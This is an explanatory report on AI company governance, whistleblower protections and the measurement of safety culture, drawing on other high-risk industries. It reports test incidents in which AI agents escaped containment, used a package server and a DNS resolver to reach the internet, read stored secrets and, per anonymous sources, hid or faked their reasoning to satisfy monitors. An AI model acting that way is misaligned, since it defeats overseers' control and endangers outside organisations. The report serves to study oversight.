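An employee who thinks a project is unsafe can raise the concern inside the company, resign, or go to a regulator or the public. Hardly anyone can stop a training run alone, so all three routes depend on persuading or pressuring someone who can. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its staff had no way to hold the company to it.

### Raising a concern inside the company

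Raising a concern internally is usually the quickest route. Colleagues can check a worrying log the same day, and the employee doesn't have to break a confidentiality agreement. It works if the warning reaches somebody who is able and willing to act. The OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face intrusion did reach top executives, who wanted the tests finished on time.

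Employees keep many concerns to themselves. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Their most common fear was that others would think badly of them. The sample was small, and recalling one such occasion doesn't mean that someone habitually stays silent. But AI researchers may have more to fear than most employees, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

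A company can't rely on its staff's predictions of what they would do, either. In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples covering 18,781 people. They found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report the wrongdoing than to whether they actually did.

Companies seem to get into less legal trouble when their staff use internal reporting systems more. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American listed companies. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years. Good management may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits, so the reporting may not be the cause.

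Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. This lets a warning reach the company's leaders even if a manager ignores it. But the process is too slow if a model is already escaping, and anonymity offers little protection when only four people have seen the relevant log.

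### Who has the authority to stop a project?

| Who | Formal power | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on-call staff | Should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In September 2026 an agent ran for two and a half hours after an automatic shutdown failed |
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Decides on training and release, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership approved Astra's release; the company paused training twice in 2026 |
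| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and the committee can halt a release | No known halt |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether a risk assessment is adequate | The company paused some training in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board, and can request an outside review | No known halt |
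| Google's "appropriate governance function" | Decides on release | None published |

On-call staff can interrupt a test, but someone more senior decides whether it resumes. Company management initiated every known pause, and there is no public case of a board or trust imposing one on an unwilling chief executive.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board hadn't publicly accused him of a specific safety failure, and many employees were hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Their revolt shows that staff can overpower a board when nearly all of them act together. They could presumably block a training run in the same way, but no AI company's staff are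 known to have tried. The employees who petitioned in July 2026 for an international way to slow AI down were asking for outside help, a much smaller step than refusing to work.

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose no money if it paused a project. But the Trust's published powers don't include ordering engineers to stop. It would have to choose directors who favoured a pause, and those directors would have to tell the chief executive to stop the project or appoint a new one who would.

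That route was weaker in practice than on paper shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that the board had seven seats in October. The Trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant. If the six directors had split evenly over a pause, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote. The Trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might dissolve the Trust.

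### What does Anthropic's listing change?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The company has five classes of common stock, but only one was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, the Trust still elects a majority of directors. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

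Public shareholders who dislike an expensive pause can therefore sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from such pressure. The votes would protect the founders equally well from shareholders who wanted more caution. Anthropic's directors also have some legal protection if they delay a model, because the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

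The Trust looks less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Employees receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on only a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, employees could help the founders overrule a Trust that wanted to stop a project, but they couldn't use those votes to stop a project themselves.

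The financial effects are mixed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would pay for a long pause. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and much of that would presumably fall due even if the company stopped training models. Anthropic also told investors in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. Having said this, its executives will find it harder to stop that research, even if they control the votes.

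A stock market listing makes it easier for employees to sell their vested shares, so some can better afford to leave. It also gives their unvested shares a daily market price, which bad safety news could lower.

### What can a resignation achieve?

A public resignation gets attention because the employee gives up money by leaving. Someone with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years forfeits about $83,000 for every month they leave early. That loss makes the warning more credible, but it also explains why so few people resign publicly. The person who leaves also loses access to the evidence and can no longer argue against the next risky decision.

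In 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Jan Leike, who had jointly led its research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

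The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that only seven gave their names. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risk, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed.

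Companies have met some of these demands. OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy not to use such terms in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But confidentiality agreements remain, so a former employee who calls a company reckless may not be free to publish the test results that would prove it.

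Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He argued that AI companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

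Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. His testimony is good evidence of what people inside both companies believe, but he did not report a specific violation at Anthropic.

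Neither company is known to have stopped a project because Coxon left, but senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill motivated largely by the resignation, according to unnamed sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Even very senior staff have asked for outside restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, Axios reported.

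### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

Employees who want to warn the public without resigning can talk to a journalist. On 24 November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about their strongest unreleased models, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors.

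Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it wouldn't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose early training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that staff have these doubts, though a company may have other reasons for not contesting a story.

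Axios's two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real and extends beyond a small group of aggrieved friends, but not how common the doubts are. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them, 25 sources would be 0.25% of the staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Worried employees are also more likely to call a reporter, although fear of dismissal keeps some of them quiet.

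Anonymity protects employees, but it also makes their claims harder to check, because readers can't tell which sources had tested the models and which had heard about them from colleagues. Some claims have outside support, such as OpenAI's published tests of how well Astra could control its written reasoning. The more serious claim that the newest models may be impossible to control has no comparable public evidence. Establishing it would require test records or an outside evaluation.

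### Which disclosures does the law protect?

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model may be legal. California's SB 53 goes further for some employees, forbidding a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists.

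Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, so a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, whatever its size.

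SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this could mean a large share of a company's staff or just part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The protections do not cover contractors, who often do safety testing. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed them by amendment.

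Employees have less to report under SB 53 when their company's safety rules are vague. Suppose one of the OpenAI responders on 27 June, who knew that agents were moving through the company's network, had wanted to tell the attorney general. Loss of control is a danger that can be reported, but the responder would also have needed reasonable cause to foresee 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Any employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. But OpenAI's account describes no halt rule in force that day that the responder could have reported the company for breaking.

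SB 53 is stronger on retaliation. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because companies and employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. OpenAI and the three safety employees it dismissed in the autumn also disagree about the reason. The law would help such people only if their concerns fell within its scope. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, LawAI notes, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

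The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. It would protect anyone in these groups who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. They could tell a regulator, Congress or a manager, but the bill as introduced doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Someone who won a retaliation case would get their job back and double back pay, and a contract could not waive these rights. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

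The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of EU law, as well as relatives who could face retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can report a failure to do so without having to predict how much harm will result. The Directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent. It may offer little protection to researchers employed under Californian contracts.

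Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shields employees of public companies who report securities fraud. If Anthropic misled investors about a model's safeguards, an employee could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

Such rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged corporate frauds in a 2010 study. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in industries where they can't. Industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

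None of these laws lets an employee halt a training run. Under SB 53, a judge can quickly order a company to stop retaliating against an employee, but a warning about the model itself goes to the attorney general. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken the law.

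## Can risk culture be measured, and does it predict accidents?

Whistleblower protections matter most at companies that ignore their own staff. Other hazardous industries have been trying for about forty years to identify such companies before an accident.

### Where "safety culture" came from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's Chernobyl reactor explosion. *Safety Culture* (1991), written by the agency's advisers, defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give it the attention its significance warrants.

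*Safety Culture* (Besnard, Boissières and colleagues, 2018) reports that investigators couldn't explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, or the Chernobyl accident three months later, by the behaviour of front-line staff alone. Failures had built up within the organisations and weakened one protection after another. Its examples from major accidents include competing departments that withhold information from each other, managers who dismiss warnings, and performance reviews that reward only output.

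The IAEA's advisers relied on what Soviet officials had told them when they first put most of the blame for Chernobyl on operators who broke the rules. In 1992 they revised that account and gave more weight to flaws in the reactor's design, which nobody had properly explained to the operators. They still blamed poor safety culture, but said it extended to the reactor's designers and regulators. Investigators of an AI accident could make the same mistake if they looked only at the engineer who was on call.

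Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, proposed a scale in 1988 that sorts organisations by how they handle information:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Managers punish them | Managers neglect them | Managers train them to do it |
| Responsibility | People avoid it | Each department sticks to its own | People share the risks |
| Contact between teams | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
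| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Judge who broke the rules | Find out what happened |
| New ideas | Crushed | Treated as a problem | Adopted |

A single company can fit all three of Westrum's types. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, different teams at OpenAI saw different parts of the trouble and nobody connected them, which is typical of a bureaucratic organisation. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed describe a pathological one, though the company disputes their account. OpenAI was closer to generative when it announced that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical before it was sure. The scale therefore probably describes a team better than a company with thousands of staff. Westrum conceded in 2004 that the link between culture and safety was not yet definitive and needed more research.

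### How surveys and audits work

Most researchers measure safety climate, which is what staff currently believe about how much their organisation values safety. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar gave workers at 20 Israeli factories a 40-item questionnaire on topics including managers' attitudes and the effect of safe working on promotion. The factories' scores broadly agreed with experienced safety inspectors' rankings. In later surveys, which are similar, staff rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers average the answers after checking that members of each group roughly agree.

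A company-wide average can be misleading. Suppose 900 employees of an AI company rate its safety at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while the other 30, who run its dangerous-capability tests, rate it at 2.1. The company's average is still 4.1, although the people with the most relevant experience think it is unsafe.

A survey also records only what people notice and are willing to report. Besnard and colleagues divide culture into a visible part, such as rules, organisation charts and stated values, and an invisible part, which consists of unwritten shared assumptions. The invisible part is harder for outsiders to observe and for managers to change. Auditors try to study it by interviewing staff, watching them work and comparing what they learn with the company's documents. They might find, for example, that nobody remembers taking part in an emergency drill that the manual requires every month.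 But audits are slow, and two auditors may disagree about what they saw.

Researchers trying to measure safety culture don't agree on what it is. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists definitions ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here", and finds that none has become universal.

### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

Safety climate predicts accidents in most workplaces, though the relationship is modest. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Differences in group climate could therefore account for about 15% of the variation in accidents. For individual workers' perceptions, the correlation was −0.14, which corresponds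 to about 2% of the variation. In 2011, Jennifer Nahrgang, Frederick Morgeson and David Hofmann pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people and found that a supportive environment was the workplace resource most consistently linked to safety across industries.

Some of this correlation arises because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt think less of their employer's attitude to safety. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later safety climate scores slightly better (a correlation of −0.29) than those scores predicted later injuries (−0.24). Sharon Clarke's 2006 review is more encouraging, because it found the link was most consistent in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

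Injury records can also hide the difference between safe and dangerous workplaces. Tahira Probst and colleagues compared official injury logs with workers' medical claims at 38 construction contractors in 2008. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. At those rates, a company with a poor climate and 100 injuries would record 19, while one with a good climate and 40 injuries would record 21, so the more dangerous company would appear slightly safer.

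The closest comparison with frontier AI is nuclear power. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues surveyed 2,876 employees at 63 American nuclear sites and published the results in 2014. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better on the regulator's safety measures at the time, but the relationship with performance a year later was less clear. None of those sites had a meltdown, so the study couldn't test whether the survey scores would predict one.

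Most of the accidents in this research are falls, cuts and similar injuries, which may have different causes from disasters. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers took a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. Consultants had given a better warning two months earlier, when they surveyed more than 1,000 of the refinery's staff and reported an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. An AI company could make the same mistake as BP if it judged its risk culture by how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers, which reveals little about whether its test environments can contain an agent.

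Testing directly whether culture predicts AI catastrophes would take a very long time. Suppose six careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and six careless ones each have a 3% chance. After five years, there would be a 40% chance that none of the careless developers had caused one, and a 30% chance that none of the twelve had, which would leave researchers with nothing to compare. They therefore have to study smaller failures and assume that these have some of the same causes.

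### Do some systems fail whatever the culture?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that culture could prevent only some accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack and little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

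The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was Perrow's main example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Other instruments appeared to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each failure was small, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

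Perrow argued that no style of management could solve the problem. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, because only they can see what is happening, but tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly, because there is no time for discussion. An organisation can't fully do both, so Perrow wanted to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, including nuclear power.

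From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to prove Perrow wrong. On American aircraft carriers, young crews landed jets on a moving deck thousands of times with few serious accidents. The ships had a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations decisions moved to whoever knew most, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known case, a seaman reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to praise the seaman.

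Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the American nuclear arsenal. He found a long series of near misses, even though the arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation and so looked like a high-reliability organisation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

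Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that the military had often hidden or explained away its near misses instead of learning from them. But the dispute is hard to settle, because Perrow's supporters can say after a safe decade that the accident hasn't happened yet, and their opponents can say after an accident that the organisation wasn't a high-reliability one. The Berkeley group had also chosen organisations because they were successful, without comparing them with similar ones that had failed.

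### Which account fits frontier AI?

Frontier AI fits Perrow's idea of complexity very well. OpenAI's package server was meant to supply software, but agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. In September an agent got out through a DNS resolver, another ordinary part of the network. AI agents may be worse than anything Perrow had in mind because, unlike valves, they can search for ways around safety equipment.

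Tight coupling fits AI development less well. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after operators shut it down, while a company can usually pause a training run and lose only time and money. Some parts of an AI incident happen fast. After the alert of 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets before anyone began shutting the tests down. But the message board was first seen more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Perrow's theory can explain why nobody foresaw the message board, but not why staff who had found it let the tests continue when they had plenty of time to stop them.

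That slack would help AI developers imitate aircraft carriers, since letting the on-call engineer stop a test is much easier than letting a sailor stop a landing. Other features of carriers fit AI development less well. Carrier crews repeat the same operation daily with equipment that changes slowly, and the navy isn't under pressure to launch its aircraft before a competitor. AI developers replace their most dangerous equipment every few months, so by the time staff have learned how one model misbehaves, they may be working with another.

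Culture therefore probably matters most between the first odd signal and the harm. If agents become able to do serious damage within minutes, that period will shrink and Perrow's account will fit better. Developers would then have to rely more on automatic shutdowns, or not run some systems at all.

### What do framework scores measure?

Nobody has yet published a safety-climate survey that compares the staff of the main AI developers. The most detailed rating comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research non-profit, who scored twelve frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They marked each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25 means it gives limited information, 75 means substantial detail with minor gaps, and 100 means an exemplary treatment. They scored "we will" higher than "we may". Two researchers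 gave the first marks and two others checked them for consistency.

The marks are combined into scores on four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. NVIDIA scored 14%, 11%, 14% and 23% on these, for an overall score of 16%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its peers would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others have already written.

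NVIDIA's 75% for risk culture comes from one criterion about awareness of risk in daily work, on which eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA earned it by describing three practices: building risk awareness into engineers' and managers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. A high-reliability organisation would have all three. The researchers set out to grade only the document, so they didn't attend a drill or ask an engineer about one. xAI got 50% on the same criterion, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

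NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips and isn't among the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities. They suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out. xAI's framework is a more direct reason to be cautious about relying on documents. The draft set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and in August it published a final framework without those capability thresholds.

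The scores can also be too low for a careful company that writes little down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a framework can earn marks for a threshold that is too high to be useful. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are a reasonable guide to what outsiders could hold a company to, but weak evidence of how its staff behave.

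### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It covers more than documents, including test results, harm already done and treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

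| Company | Index: overall | Index: governance and accountability | SaferAI: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 15% |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not scored |
| xAI | F | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | F | F | Not scored |

Among the companies covered by both ratings, Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second on governance, but the order of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is reversed. Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence each rating uses. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75% for its promise to protect whistleblowers. The index's reviewers also looked at track records, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that didn't match their policies. They were harshest about Meta,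 which has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company.

The index comes closer to measuring conduct, but it has drawbacks. Its reviewers had no fixed weights, so a reader can't work out exactly why a company got a C instead of a B. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organisation. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, which measures agreement with the institute's aims as much as how careful the company is. The institute admits that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture.

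The four companies with the highest grades, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have all confirmed that their models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. This may only reflect how many agents these companies run and how much they disclose, but nobody can yet use the grades to predict which developer will have the next accident.

Model behavior is another kind of evidence about a company's risk culture. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that scores how models behave as autonomous agents. Scores varied widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. Such scores reflect a company's actual models rather than its promises. But a company with a poor risk culture could still train a well-behaved model and then ignore a warning sign while testing the next one.

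### What is known about Chinese developers?

Very little of the available evidence concerns how people work inside Chinese AI companies. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published frontier safety frameworks when the institute graded them. Of the three, only Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had promised one, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. Reviewers thought it more open than its Chinese peers, but they called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

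A missing framework may mean something different in China, where companies have to register their algorithms with the authorities and pass security assessments before they launch a product. Penalties for breaking the relevant laws include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. These companies have less reason to publish voluntary promises. However, the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI, so compliance doesn't show that a company is ready for a model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

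The institute's reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some thought there was too little to grade at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others gave weight to the fact that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported. As with the construction contractors, a clean record can result from good practice or poor reporting. The low grades are a fair judgement of the companies' transparency, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an engineer at DeepSeek could stop a test.

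### Can a company install a better culture?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety emerges from the way people, incentives, software and rules interact, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. They would therefore object to treating culture as a list of features. A company can't expect to become safe by adding a culture programme to an otherwise unchanged organisation.

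They warn against "risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documents that staff complete without asking whether they prevent harm. Under business pressure, for example, Boeing cut back safety work on a new flight-control system for the 737 MAX and told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version had key differences that Boeing hadn't explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The tanker evidence was genuine but came from a different aircraft. Similarly, a drill for stolen passwords could satisfy NVIDIA's framework without preparing anyone for an AI agent that escapes.

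Kroll and colleagues reject the whole question of existential risk from future AI, which they think distracts from the harms of real systems. The Hugging Face intrusion makes that position harder to defend, because a real system carried out a form of the escape they consider speculative. They also recommend some separate measures, including senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics and honest self-examination after near misses. These can help only if they change what happens when safety conflicts with a deadline.

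### What would better indicators count?

Outsiders should therefore measure what a company does when something goes wrong, starting with near misses, because they are far more common than disasters. American pilots have reported theirs to NASA since 1976, rather than to the regulator that can punish them. A high number of reports isn't necessarily bad. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that nurses in better-led hospital units reported more drug errors, apparently because they felt safer admitting them. The share of near misses that staff reported before an automatic monitor found them would be more informative than the total.

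The time from alert to halt is harder to misread, as long as it is measured from the right starting point. OpenAI's time fell from about five and a half hours on 19 July to about two and a half in September, although two incidents can't establish a trend. But measured from when staff first saw agents using the message board in May, the July time was about eight weeks. A company should publish both times, because the time from the alert mainly measures its emergency response, while the time from the first sighting measures whether anyone took the early signs seriously.

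Halts that turned out to be unnecessary would also show how cautious a company is. If one alert in fifty marks the start of a serious escape, a company that stops for every alert will have 49 false alarms for each real one. Few companies could stop that often, but one that has never stopped a test for a false alarm is almost certainly waiting too long. Companies should also record what happened to the person who called the halt. The seaman who lost a tool was given a ceremony, and an engineer whose halt loses a day of computing should at least not get a worse performance review for it.

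Delayed launches are the most visible sign that safety can override the schedule, but they are easy to misinterpret. A well-prepared company may not need a delay, as with Claude Opus 4, and outsiders can't measure a delay like Astra's without knowing the planned release date. Developers could give an outside body their planned date and safety requirements in advance, so that it could see whether either changed before launch.

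Companies would learn to game any of these numbers once their reputations depended on them. A manager could relabel near misses as routine model behaviour, or announce an unrealistic launch date so that the delay looks like a safety decision. An outsider would therefore need to sample the original alerts, including those that staff closed without action, and interview staff privately. Survey results for the staff closest to the tests should be reported separately, so that the concerns of 30 worried people aren't lost in an average with 900 satisfied colleagues.

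## Which rules try to improve risk management inside AI companies?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether an outsider may read their closed alerts or question their testers in private. Since 2025, governments have begun to limit that freedom and to tell companies how to organise their own checks. These rules can change incentives through fines and research norms through reporting duties, but they cannot make an engineer believe that a model is dangerous.

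### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms large enough to threaten public safety or society as a whole. They may also comply by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). As chairs, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald drafted the Code's safety and security chapter (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025).

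Risk culture comes under Commitment 8 of that chapter. In the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible, and "promoting a healthy risk culture". Three measures fill in the details:

- **Measure 8.1** divides responsibility into four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. A different executive, who doesn't run research or products, supports and monitors them. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works and reports to the overseers.
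- **Measure 8.2** requires management to make sure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- **Measure 8.3** requires the company to promote a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. Its examples of a healthy culture include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Others are anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people actually use, and protection for whistleblowers.

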